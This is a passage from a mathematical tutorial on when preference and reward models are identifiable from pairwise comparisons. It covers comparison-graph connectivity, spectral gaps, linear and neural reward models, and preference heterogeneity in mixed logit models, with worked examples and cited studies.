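With enough data, these choices stop mattering for pairs that the graph connects. The simulations in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking* (2017) use a penalty that shrinks as the number of comparisons per pair grows.

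When the graph has separate components, collecting more data does not remove the effect of a ridge penalty. In the example with D and E, the penalty centres each component on zero. As the data grow, the scores approach 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C, and 0.5 and −0.5 for D and E. The model then predicts that A beats D 62% of the time, although nobody has compared any response in one component with any in the other. The software reports a full ranking of the five responses without indicating that part of it is arbitrary, so it is worth checking the graph before fitting the model.

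### How error accumulates along a path

In the earlier example with 100 comparisons of A and B, A wins with probability p = 0.731, so its share of wins has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), or about 0.0443. Near p, the log-odds change 1 / (p(1 − p)), or about 5.09, times as fast as the share. The estimated gap therefore has a standard error of about 0.0443 × 5.09, or 0.23. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) use the same approximation in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*.

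If annotators also compare B with C 100 times, we can estimate the gap from A to C by adding the two gaps. Their errors are independent, so the variances add:

√(0.051 + 0.051) = 0.32.

A chain of ten such steps would have a standard error of 0.71, compared with a true gap of 10.

Comparing A with C directly isn't much more precise. A wins 88.1% of the time, so each comparison is less informative than one between closely matched responses, and 100 comparisons give a standard error of 0.31. The direct method uses only half as many comparisons as going through B, though, and combining the two estimates reduces the standard error to 0.22.

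These calculations follow the rules for electrical resistors. A pair with m comparisons acts like a resistor with resistance 1 / (m·p(1 − p)). Resistances add along a path, and extra paths between two responses reduce the total resistance between them. This total, measured across the whole network, is called the effective resistance. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that in large, sufficiently well-connected graphs, the squared standard error of a gap is approximately the effective resistance between the two responses.

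The shape of the graph can therefore matter as much as the number of comparisons. Hendrickx and colleagues bound the relative error in the strengths for a fixed number of comparisons per compared pair. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound grows as √n for a chain of n items and for two dense clusters at the ends of a long chain, but it stays constant for a star, where every other item is compared only with one central item.

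### The spectral gap

It is useful to have one number for how well a graph transmits information. Let m_ij be the number of comparisons between responses i and j, and let v_i be a change in the score of response i. The sum

Σ m_ij (v_i − v_j)², over all pairs,

measures how much these changes affect the gaps that annotators compare. The spectral gap λ₂ is the smallest possible value of this sum when the changes add up to zero and their squares add up to one. If λ₂ is small, we can alter the scores substantially with little effect on the observed choices, so the data are a weak guide to those scores.

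Mathematicians also call λ₂ the Fiedler value or the algebraic connectivity. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each response's total number of comparisons on the diagonal and −m_ij elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between them. *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs* (Osting, Brune and Osher, 2012) explains that λ₂ is positive if and only if the graph is connected.

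The table compares four ways to spend 900 comparisons on ten equally good responses.

| Design | Spectral gap | Largest standard error of any gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of five, with 44 comparisons per pair inside each group and 20 for one pair between them | 7.0 | 0.52 |
| A chain of nine pairs, 100 comparisons each | 9.8 | 0.60 |
| A star of nine pairs, 100 comparisons each | 100 | 0.28 |
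| All 45 pairs, 20 comparisons each | 200 | 0.20 |

Effective resistance gives the error for each pair, while the spectral gap only gives an upper limit on these errors, so it doesn't rank the first two designs by their largest error. The first design has a lower largest error than the chain but a slightly higher average squared error, because all 25 score differences between its groups depend on the same 20 comparisons. For equally good responses, the squared standard error is at most 8/λ₂, and the star and the full design reach this limit.

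Shah and colleagues prove a similar bound for the total squared error of all the scores. The bound is inversely proportional to the spectral gap, so a developer with a fixed budget should look for pairs that increase the gap. Osting and colleagues tried this on Yahoo! film ratings converted into comparisons. Adding a few well-chosen pairs made the ranking much more informative, while adding the same number of random pairs had no appreciable effect. They also suggest that American college football could improve its rankings by scheduling more games between teams from different conferences. These results use numerical differences, such as score margins, but the advice to link weakly connected groups also applies to choices.

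### How sparse the graph can be

With thousands of responses, comparing every pair is too expensive. Suppose that a developer instead includes each pair at random with probability p. A given response then has no comparisons at all with probability of about e^(−np), so the expected number of such responses is about n·e^(−np). This equals 1 when

p = log n / n.

For 1,000 responses, the threshold is 0.69%, or about 3,450 of the 499,500 possible pairs. At half the threshold, about 32 responses would have no comparisons, and their scores would be unidentifiable. At twice the threshold, the expected number of such responses falls to 0.001, and the graph is very likely to be connected. Choosing pairs deliberately takes fewer comparisons, since a chain or a star connects 1,000 responses with only 999.

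Estimating all the gaps accurately requires a connected graph, and researchers took two decades to show that random graphs only slightly denser than connectivity requires are sufficient. As Fang and colleagues recount, Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that the largest error shrinks to zero as the number of responses n grows if annotators compare every pair. By 2020, others had reduced the required probability p of comparing a pair to order (log n)³/n, and further work reduced it to log n / n, the best possible order. These results assume that the range of the scores stays bounded. If p is a fixed multiple of log n / n, the number of comparisons per pair must also grow for the largest error to vanish.

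Real comparisons are rarely spread so evenly. Han and colleagues allow each pair to have its own probability of being compared, and need only the smallest to be of larger order than (log n)²/n. Bong and Rinaldo give a condition for any graph under which a finite estimate is likely to exist. If we weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is now the probability that one side wins, and the resulting spectral gap is at least 2 log n, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√n, which is 2% for 10,000 responses.

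Public datasets fall on both sides of these thresholds. For Chatbot Arena, Fang and colleagues list about 136,000 comparisons among 53 chatbots, an average of nearly 100 per pair. For HH-RLHF, they list about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears in one comparison. Connecting that many responses would take at least 319,999 pairs, and annotators would have to compare answers to different prompts. Even within a pair, a single choice makes the estimated score difference infinite, because it shows which response was preferred but not by how much, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*. Reward models avoid both problems by computing every score from the text with one shared function.

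## Recovering a reward function across many prompts

In a typical preference dataset, each prompt has only two responses, so the comparison graph consists of thousands of separate pairs. MultiPref, which Kaufmann and colleagues used in their experiments, has 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses, or about two per prompt. Developers use data like these to score new responses to new prompts, so they must assume that one function gives the scores for every prompt.

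### One comparison per prompt

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 prompts with one pair of responses each. If every response has its own score, there are 20,000 scores in 10,000 unconnected components. Even if annotators repeated these comparisons forever, we would learn only the score difference within each pair, and nothing about a third response to any prompt.

A reward model scores a new response by its similarity to other responses. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that if response a beat b, and c is similar to b, a smooth function will tend to score a above c. The recorded choices alone don't support this inference, because a lookup table with arbitrary scores for every unseen response would fit them equally well.

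### The rank condition for a linear score

The simplest shared function is a weighted sum. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers, called features, that describe response y to prompt x. They might be a word count and a count of errors, or an embedding, the list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. The score is

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y),

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. If d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between the features of two responses, y beats y′ with probability σ(w · d). As Liu and colleagues explain, fitting this model is a logistic regression on feature differences.

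The weights are identifiable if and only if the feature differences in the data span the feature space, meaning that every possible difference is a weighted sum of observed ones. To prove this, suppose that weights w and w′ give the same probability for every observed pair. Then (w − w′) · d = 0 for every observed difference d. If the differences span the space, only w − w′ = 0 satisfies all these equations. If they don't, some nonzero vector v satisfies v · d = 0 for every observed d, and we can add any multiple of v to w without changing any of these probabilities.

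For example, suppose the features are correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. For the sky prompt, annotators prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one of the same length 88.1% of the time, so the weight of correctness is 2. For a prompt about why the sea is salty, the correct answer is 100 words longer than the incorrect one and wins 73.1% of the time. The two weights must add up to 1, so the weight of length is −1. We can now predict that if two correct answers about volcanoes differ by 100 words, the longer one will win 26.9% of the time.

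No comparison connects these three prompts. The prediction depends on the assumption that 100 extra words lower the reward by one point on every prompt. If people liked long answers about volcanoes, the prediction would be wrong, and we couldn't tell from the first two prompts.

The condition requires at least as many pairs as features. Liu and colleagues list embedding sizes of 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If there are fewer pairs than features and the feature differences are linearly independent, some set of weights correctly predicts every recorded winner. This is the separation problem again, so no finite estimate exists without a penalty.

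When the observed feature differences don't span the feature space, the reward gap is still identifiable for some new pairs, namely those whose feature difference is a weighted sum of the observed ones.

A model can also combine feature weights with a separate score for each item. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives an identifiability condition based on a matrix with one row for each comparison, one column for each item except a reference item, and one column for each covariate. The scores and weights are identifiable if this matrix has full column rank. Including length as a covariate violates the condition if each response has a fixed length because, as Fang and colleagues note, an item's score can include the effect of any feature that never changes. Display position can satisfy the condition, since it varies between comparisons.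 Reward models avoid the problem by leaving out the separate scores, which assumes that the features capture everything annotators care about.

### Features of the prompt

A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both responses, so its difference is zero and any weight on it fits the data equally well. We therefore can't learn whether answers about physics deserve higher scores than poems by comparing responses to the same prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues make the same point about datasets that compare poems with poems and code with code but never poems with code.

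The prompt can still affect which response people prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in a story. They suggest a score of β(z − γ)², where z is how concise the response is, γ is the best level for that type of task, and β is negative. The gap between responses with conciseness z and z′ is

β(z − z′)(z + z′ − 2γ).

This depends on γ, so the effect of the task doesn't cancel. Two pairs of summaries with different average conciseness determine β and γ for summaries, unless β is zero, in which case every γ fits. The best level for summaries is therefore generically identifiable. The best level for stories can be learned only if annotators compare stories too.

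### Features that always rise together

Suppose that in every pair, the response with one more correct fact is also 100 words longer. If annotators choose it 73.1% of the time, the weights of a fact and of 100 words must add up to 1. The data contain no further information about either weight, however many prompts there are. All four rows of this table fit the data perfectly.

| Weight of one fact | Weight of 100 words | One more fact, same length | 100 more words, same facts |
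|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 2 | −1 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| −1 | 2 | 26.9% | 88.1% |

The last two columns give the predicted chance that annotators choose the response with the extra fact or the extra words. In the third row, annotators value facts and dislike padding. In the fourth, they dislike facts but like padding enough to accept them.

A ridge penalty selects one answer, but which one depends on the units. If we measure length in hundreds of words, a weak penalty gives each feature a weight of 0.5. If we measure it in single words, the weights are about 0.0001 for a fact and 0.01 for a word, so length accounts for nearly all of the estimated reward.

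Testing on held-out pairs from the same source doesn't help, because length and accuracy rise together there too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out choices well but leads to poor behaviour when an agent optimises it. This can happen when the reward relies on nuisance features, which correlate with what people want but don't affect their preferences.

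The developer can separate the weights by collecting pairs in which the features vary independently, for example by padding an answer without adding facts. If the padded version wins 26.9% of the time, only the third row fits. But with few such pairs, the estimates of the individual weights are imprecise. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 comparisons have the original pattern and 100 compare padded answers with unpadded ones. The standard error is about 0.02 for the sum of the weights but 0.23 for the weight of length, the same as if the developer had collected only the 100 padded comparisons.

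A subtler failure occurs when a prompt feature determines a response feature. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that professional topics may always lead to formal answers. If so, both responses to a work question are formal, and annotators never reveal whether they would prefer an informal one.

### What changes with a neural network

Neural reward models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function. If r(x, y) fits the data, so does r(x, y) + g(x) for any function g of the prompt, because g(x) cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 arbitrary constants rather than one. For example, a network could add 5 points to the reward of every answer to a physics question without changing any predicted choice.

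The network's parameters are not unique either. Many networks contain units that output v · max(0, u · φ), where u is a list of input weights and v is an output weight. Doubling u and halving v leaves the output unchanged, as does swapping two units along with their connections. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants the scores.

The gaps between scores can still be identifiable. For a pair that annotators compare, the gap is the log-odds of their choice, regardless of the network. For a new pair, whether the gap is identifiable depends on which functions the network can represent. If two of those functions agree on every gap in the training data but disagree on the new pair, the new gap is not identifiable. A network large enough to give any text any score would leave all such gaps undetermined. In practice, developers rely on training's tendency to find smooth functions, a tendency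 that is not part of the probability model.

### Connectivity and margin

Pukdee and colleagues turn this idea into a number, the connectivity degree. For a reward function f, let Δf = f(x, y) − f(x, y′) be its gap for a pair. The connectivity degree is

λ = inf over f and g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²],

where f and g are any two functions that the model can represent, E_train averages over the comparisons in the data, and E_test averages over the pairs that the developer cares about. The symbol inf means the lowest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. A small λ means that two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs while disagreeing substantially on the test pairs. If λ is positive, two functions that fit the training probabilities perfectly must have the same gaps on the test pairs, so those gaps are identifiable.

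For a linear score, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the spread of feature differences in training with their spread in testing. Suppose the differences in two features have the same variance in both sets. If they are uncorrelated in the test pairs but have a correlation of 0.9 in the training pairs, λ is 0.1. If the training correlation is 1, λ is zero, as in the example of facts and length. For a fixed list of responses, λ is proportional to the spectral gap.

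The second quantity is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two responses. A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin itself. For example, an error of 0.4 can reverse the order when the margin is 0.2 but not when it is 1.

Let r* be the true reward function and r̂ the fitted one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

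E_test[(Δr̂ − Δr*)²] ≤ K / (λ · c_B) · (complexity + M_B · √(log(2/δ) / n)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, K is a constant, and complexity measures how well the model can fit random labels. B is a limit on the size of the scores, with c_B = σ(2B)(1 − σ(2B)) and M_B = log(1 + e^(2B)). The error in the gaps therefore falls with more data, simpler models and higher connectivity. This version assumes the model can represent the true scores and that the chosen and rejected responses come from independent sources, as in the earlier example with two generators. For the theorem, the researchers draw the two responses in each test pair independently and divide by half of E_test, but the constant absorbs this difference.

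A second bound is on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model puts in the true order. For any threshold t, accuracy is at least the share of pairs with a true gap of t or more, minus the average squared error divided by t². If 90% of pairs have a gap of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.04, accuracy is at least 86%.

The researchers tested these ideas on the same kind of 16 artificial items as before. They varied the rejected responses from mostly poor to mostly excellent, adjusting the chosen ones so that the true scores stayed the same. Connectivity was 3.97 at the best setting in their table but 0.03 and 0.006 at the two extremes, where most comparisons involved the same few responses. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high. Choosing the rejected responses to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were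 already large.

### A test on four datasets

Pukdee and colleagues also tried real data, taking 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety; SHP, which draws on Reddit votes; and UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions. They trained a linear score on each dataset, using fixed embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested every score on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The test labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

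| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but gives higher accuracy than both safety datasets, which have much lower connectivity to the test pairs. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and it gives the highest accuracy. The researchers conclude that both margin and connectivity matter, and that connectivity explains differences in accuracy that margin does not.

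Four datasets are weak evidence for this, because an explanation with two quantities can easily fit four results. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF and a slightly larger margin, but its accuracy is no better. The datasets also differ in topic and in the source of their labels, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of being tested on its own kind of prompt. Averaging over five random seeds reduced the noise from training, but the comparison still rests on four datasets.

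The measurements have problems too. The theory concerns margins between true scores, but the table reports margins between learned scores. Doubling a model's weights would double its learned margins without changing its accuracy. Connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is about 0.0009. This is probably sampling noise, because λ depends on the weakest of 4,096 directions and the researchers had only 10,000 training pairs. A stronger test would vary connectivity by selecting different pairs from the same data source.

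The error bound is also too loose to predict accuracy in this setting. If gaps of 10 are common, B must be at least 5, and at B = 5, 1/c_B is about 22,000. With the connectivities in the table, the bound on the average squared error is in the millions unless K is tiny, even though the error cannot exceed 400 when B is 5. The theorem can help identify which properties of the data to improve, but not calculate how much data to collect.

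Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also find that clear preferences help. They bound regret, which is how much worse a reward model's choice is than the best one. The bound is tighter when the better response's chance of winning is well above 50%.

### Convergence for neural Bradley–Terry models

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask whether a neural network would learn the true scores if it had enough comparisons. They presented the final version of this work at the ICLR conference as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They treat the embedding as fixed and assume that the true score is a smooth function of it and that choice probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1. They then prove that a suitable network,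 trained close enough to the best fit, predicts the choice probabilities with an error that shrinks to zero. The error is a KL divergence with a cap on extreme values, and apart from logarithmic factors, its upper bound is proportional to

n^(−s / (s + k)),

where n is the number of comparisons, k is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and s is larger for smoother scores and rarer extreme probabilities.

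The rate depends heavily on k, the dimension of the embedding. If s is 4 and k is 2, halving the bound takes 2.8 times as many comparisons. If k is 4,096, it takes 2¹⁰²⁵ times as many, a number with over 300 digits. Real reward models learn from far less data, so their success must depend on structure that the theorem doesn't assume, such as preferences that vary along only a few directions in the embedding.

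An error of one percentage point in a choice probability changes the estimated reward gap by about 0.04 when the probability is near 50%, but by about 1 when it is near 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with similar scores. Pukdee and colleagues' theory favors large margins, but for a different goal. Two responses with a large gap are easy to put in the right order, even though the size of the gap is hard to measure precisely.

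Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to an additive constant. This requires comparisons between responses to different prompts, which their framework allows. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the scores can be determined only up to an arbitrary additive function of the prompt.

### Whether the order is enough

Sun and colleagues go on to argue that developers don't need the gaps at all. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects this pick, so the reward model only needs what Sun and colleagues call order consistency:

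(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0

for any two responses with different true scores. The learned score is then an increasing function of the true one.

Developers observe annotators' noisy choices, not the true order. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that matches nearly all the choices also gets most of the true order right, but their theorem requires the model to match more than 85% of them. In the sky example, even the true scores would match only 78% of choices if annotators compared all three pairs equally often, so the theorem doesn't cover preferences this noisy.

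One alternative to the Bradley–Terry model is ordinary classification. The developer splits each comparison into two examples, labels the chosen response a win and the rejected one a loss, and trains a classifier to predict the label from one response at a time. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the response's score. This works with almost any standard classifier, including decision trees.

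If annotators compare all three sky responses equally often, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B wins 50% and C wins 19.4%. The classifier's scores would be 1.42, 0 and −1.42, which have the right order but the wrong gaps. The order can also be wrong if some responses are compared with higher-scoring ones than others are. Suppose a fourth response, D, has a score of 3, and 90% of A's comparisons are with D and 10% with B, while 90% of B's are with C and 10% with A. A then wins 31.5% of the time and B wins 68.5%, so the classifier ranks B above A. The Bradley–Terry model would recover the right order from the same data because it accounts for which responses each one was compared with.

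Sun and colleagues compared the two methods in over 12,000 runs. They used six language models, two sets of prompts from HH-RLHF, three ways of choosing pairs, six levels of label noise, four amounts of data, three reward models and five random seeds. The reward models were a Bradley–Terry network, a classification network and a classifier made of decision trees. An existing "golden" reward model labelled the pairs in place of human annotators, and between 5% and 38% of its labels were wrong. They then had each trained reward model pick the best of 500 responses and measured how much the golden model's score improved.

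Classification generally did better than the Bradley–Terry network, especially with noisy labels, but the network did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the methods learn from limited data, not from the formula being false. The experiments don't show which method is better for human choices, which may not follow the formula.

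Comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, most of all when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality. When each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model. Randomly chosen pairs had score gaps almost as small, so this problem is probably common. When each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten, comparing across prompts made little difference.

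Comparisons across prompts can also identify the weights of prompt features. However, the golden reward model could easily rank a recipe against a proof, a comparison that a person might find meaningless. If its developers trained it only on comparisons within prompts, its ranking of recipes and proofs was partly arbitrary, and the new reward models learned to reproduce that ranking.

Recovering only the order of the responses loses information that some decisions require. Suppose a developer must choose between a language model that always gives response B and one that gives A and C equally often. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the two models have the same average score. With scores of 2, 1.9 and 0, the first model is better, and with 2, 0.1 and 0, the second is. The order is the same in all three cases. The developer also needs to know the size of the gaps to decide which prompts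 justify generating 500 responses. A developer who knows only that A ranks above B can't tell whether 51% or 99% of annotators would choose A.

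## Recovering differences between people

The models so far give each response one score for everyone. If annotators have different tastes, a developer may also want to know, for example, how many people prefer short answers and how strongly. Researchers call such differences heterogeneity, to distinguish them from noise in one person's answers. If each annotator judges only one pair and the data don't show who they are, populations with very different preferences can produce the same choices, even with unlimited data.

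### Two populations with the same pairwise choices

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gives an example with two populations and three options. The paper is about language models that receive conflicting instructions, but the arithmetic is the same for annotators who rank three responses.

| Ranking, best first | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
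| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

In population 1, the 50% with the first ranking prefer A to B. In population 2, 50% also prefer A to B, made up of the 20% with the first ranking and the 30% with the last. In both populations, 70% prefer A to C and 70% prefer B to C, because 30% rank C first and everyone else ranks it last. The populations therefore have the same three pairwise probabilities but different favourites. A is the favourite of 50% of population 1 and 20% of population 2, while B is the favourite of 20% of population 1 and 50% of population 2.

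These probabilities also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. A and B have equal scores, and C's score is lower by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that annotators agree. With these scores, Luce's formula predicts that 18% of people would choose C from all three responses, but C is the favourite of 30% in both populations.

Asking some people to choose the best of three solves the problem here. Everyone who prefers B to C either has B as their favourite or ranks the responses A, B, C. The share with that ranking is therefore

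P(A, then B, then C) = P(B beats C) − P(B is the best of three),

which is 70% − 20% = 50% in population 1 and 70% − 50% = 20% in population 2. Similar subtractions give the shares of the other five rankings.

How well pairwise choices predict choices among more options depends in practice on who is choosing. Laddha and colleagues fitted models to language models' choices between two conflicting instructions, then used them to predict which instruction would win among three or five. On a scale where 0% is a uniform guess and 100% is a forecast based on the observed frequencies, their best-informed simple model scored 60% to 76% for the Qwen 3 family but only 6% to 32% for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

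With four responses, even the best-of-three method can't distinguish some populations. Suppose A is a short correct answer, B a long correct one, C a short wrong one and D a long wrong one. Everyone prefers correct answers to wrong ones. In one population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C, so each person consistently likes either short or long answers. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D, so people who like short correct answers like long wrong ones. People's choices depend only on how they rank A and B if a correct answer is available, and only on how they rank C and D otherwise. No single choice depends on both preferences, so the populations are observationally equivalent whatever set of responses people choose from. Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, credit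 this kind of example to the mathematician Peter Fishburn.

Counting unknowns also shows that choice probabilities alone can't determine the full distribution of rankings. Four responses have 24 possible rankings and so 23 free shares, but choices from every possible set of responses provide only 17 free probabilities. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) shows that these probabilities still determine some useful quantities, such as the share of people who rank each response first, second, third or last. To recover the whole distribution, researchers need to follow the same people across several choices or make assumptions about how preferences depend on the features of the options.

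### Weights that differ between people

The linear reward model already describes responses by their features, such as length and correctness, but it gives everyone the same weights. Now let each person have their own list of weights, β, and let f(β) be the density of these weights in the population. Economists call this the random-coefficients logit model, or mixed logit. If d is the difference between the features of y and y′, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y is

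P(y beats y′) = ∫ σ(β · d) f(β) dβ.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that f is not identifiable, even if annotators compare pairs with every possible d. Suppose that half the population has weights β and the other half has the exact opposite, −β. Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t),

P(y beats y′) = 0.5·σ(β · d) + 0.5·σ(−β · d) = 0.5.

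Every comparison is an even split, whatever β is. A population with strong opposing views therefore produces the same data as one with mild opposing views, or one in which nobody cares about any of the features.

The same cancellation affects populations that are not evenly split. The function h(t) = σ(t) − 0.5 is odd, meaning that h(−t) = −h(t). We can divide any density f into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

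f₊(β) = (f(β) + f(−β)) / 2 and f₋(β) = (f(β) − f(−β)) / 2.

When we integrate h(β · d) against f₊, the contributions of β and −β cancel, which leaves

P(y beats y′) = 0.5 + ∫ h(β · d) f₋(β) dβ.

Only the antisymmetric part affects the choices, so we can replace the symmetric part with any other symmetric function that keeps f a valid density. This holds for every link function with F(t) + F(−t) = 1, so switching from logistic to normal noise doesn't make the symmetric part identifiable.

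For example, suppose that 60% of people gain one point of utility from every extra 100 words and 40% lose one point. If one response is d hundred words longer than another, it wins with probability

0.6·σ(d) + 0.4·σ(−d) = 0.4 + 0.2·σ(d).

Suppose instead that 20% of people gain one point and the other 80% don't care about length. The longer response wins with probability 0.2·σ(d) + 0.8 × 0.5, the same as before. A developer who makes every answer longer would annoy 40% of the first population and nobody in the second, but we can't tell from pairwise choices which population the annotators come from.

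Suppose we match each person with someone who has the opposite weights until no more matches are possible, counting people whose weights are all zero as already matched. If the features vary enough to determine f₋, we can recover from the choices the weights of everyone left over and the total share of people who were matched, but nothing about how strongly the matched people feel. In the first population above, we can match the 40% who dislike length with 40% who like it, which leaves 20% who like it. The choices would be the same if the matched 80% were all indifferent, or if half had a weight of 3 and half had a weight of −3.

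### What a third option adds

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove that choices among three or more options can determine the whole distribution f, even if each person chooses only once. Translated to annotators and responses, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, the theorem has four conditions:

- Each annotator chooses from at least three responses.
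- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero, though the range can be tiny.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Extreme weights are rare enough. If m_k is the average of ‖β‖^k, every m_k must be finite and the sum of m_k^(−1/k) over all k must be infinite. This is Carleman's condition, which ensures that the moments of a distribution (the averages of its powers and their products) determine it. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it, but the log-normal does not.

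To see why the third response matters, suppose that two of the responses have all their features at zero and the third differs from them by d. A person with weights β chooses the third response with probability g(β · d), where

g(t) = e^t / (2 + e^t).

This is the logistic curve shifted to the right by log 2. At t = 0 it equals one third, and increasing t by 1 raises the probability by more than decreasing t by 1 lowers it, so opposite tastes no longer cancel. Someone with β · d = 1 chooses the third response 57.6% of the time, and someone with β · d = −1 chooses it 15.5% of the time. The average of the two is 36.6%, compared with 33.3% for indifferent people.

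The table applies this to three populations with the same pairwise choices. The long answer has 100 more words than each short one.

| Change in utility per 100 extra words | Long answer beats one short answer | Long answer chosen over two short ones |
|---|---|---|
| +1 for 20%, 0 for 80% | 54.6% | 38.2% |
| +1 for 60%, −1 for 40% | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| +1 for 20%, +3 for 40%, −3 for 40% | 54.6% | 48.9% |

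The proof extends this idea to the whole distribution. With one feature, the kth derivative of the choice probability with respect to d, taken at d = 0, is

g⁽ᵏ⁾(0) · E[β^k],

where E means the average over the population. We can observe the derivative on the left from how choices respond to small changes in d, and we know g, so dividing gives E[β^k] unless g⁽ᵏ⁾(0) is zero. For g above, the first two derivatives at zero are 2/9 and 2/27, so the choices reveal both the average weight and the average squared weight. For a choice between two responses, the logistic function takes the place of g, and its second derivative at zero is zero. The spread of the weights therefore has no effect on that derivative.

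Bajari, Fox and colleagues (2009), in an earlier version of the same paper, show that this pattern continues. With two options, only the even-order derivatives vanish at zero, so pairwise choices reveal E[β] and E[β³] but not E[β²] or E[β⁴]. With J + 1 options, each derivative at zero is a fraction whose numerator is J times a polynomial in J with integer coefficients, the first and last of which are 1 or −1. By the rational root theorem, J = 1 is the only positive integer at which this polynomial can be zero. With three or more options, J is at least 2, so no derivative vanishes and the choices reveal every moment.

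These distributions can be hard to estimate even though they are identifiable. Even for the first two populations in the table, which have the simplest possible differences, the gap between 40.8% and 38.2% reaches two standard errors only after about 1,400 three-way choices. Finer details of the distribution depend on higher derivatives of the choice probabilities, which are much harder to measure. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that small errors in the choice probabilities may cause large errors in f.

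The second condition is a problem for text because some features of text are discrete. Length varies almost continuously, but an answer about the South African president either names the right person or doesn't. The theorem doesn't cover weights on discrete features, and Bajari and colleagues knew of no work that had identified a distribution of such weights.

The theorem also assumes that the noise in each person's choices is independent Gumbel noise. Pairwise choices can't confirm this, because reversed Gumbel noise gives the same pairwise probabilities. If the noise were reversed, the population in the first row of the table would choose the long answer over two short ones 39.0% of the time. A developer who assumed Gumbel noise and weights of 1, 0 or −1 would conclude from this figure that about 13% of people dislike long answers, when nobody does. The two short answers could also be near-duplicates,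 like the two red buses. Indifferent people might then choose the long answer half the time, which looks like strong disagreement about length. More varied choices may reveal that the model fits badly, but the developer still has to infer both the noise and the differences between people from the same three-way data.

### Assumptions that make pairs sufficient

Pairwise choices lose information about the distribution of people's weights only if some people have opposite weights. Economists have used this fact since 1998, when Ichimura and Thompson proved that the distribution is identifiable if all the weight vectors lie on the same side of some plane through the origin. This condition holds if everyone's weight on one feature has the same sign. For example, we can usually assume that nobody prefers to pay a higher price.

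Gautier and Kitamura (2013), in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*, give a formula for recovering the distribution in this case. Wherever f(β) is positive, f(−β) must be zero, so f₋(β) is exactly half of f(β). Therefore

f(β) = 2f₋(β) where f₋(β) is positive, and f(β) = 0 elsewhere.

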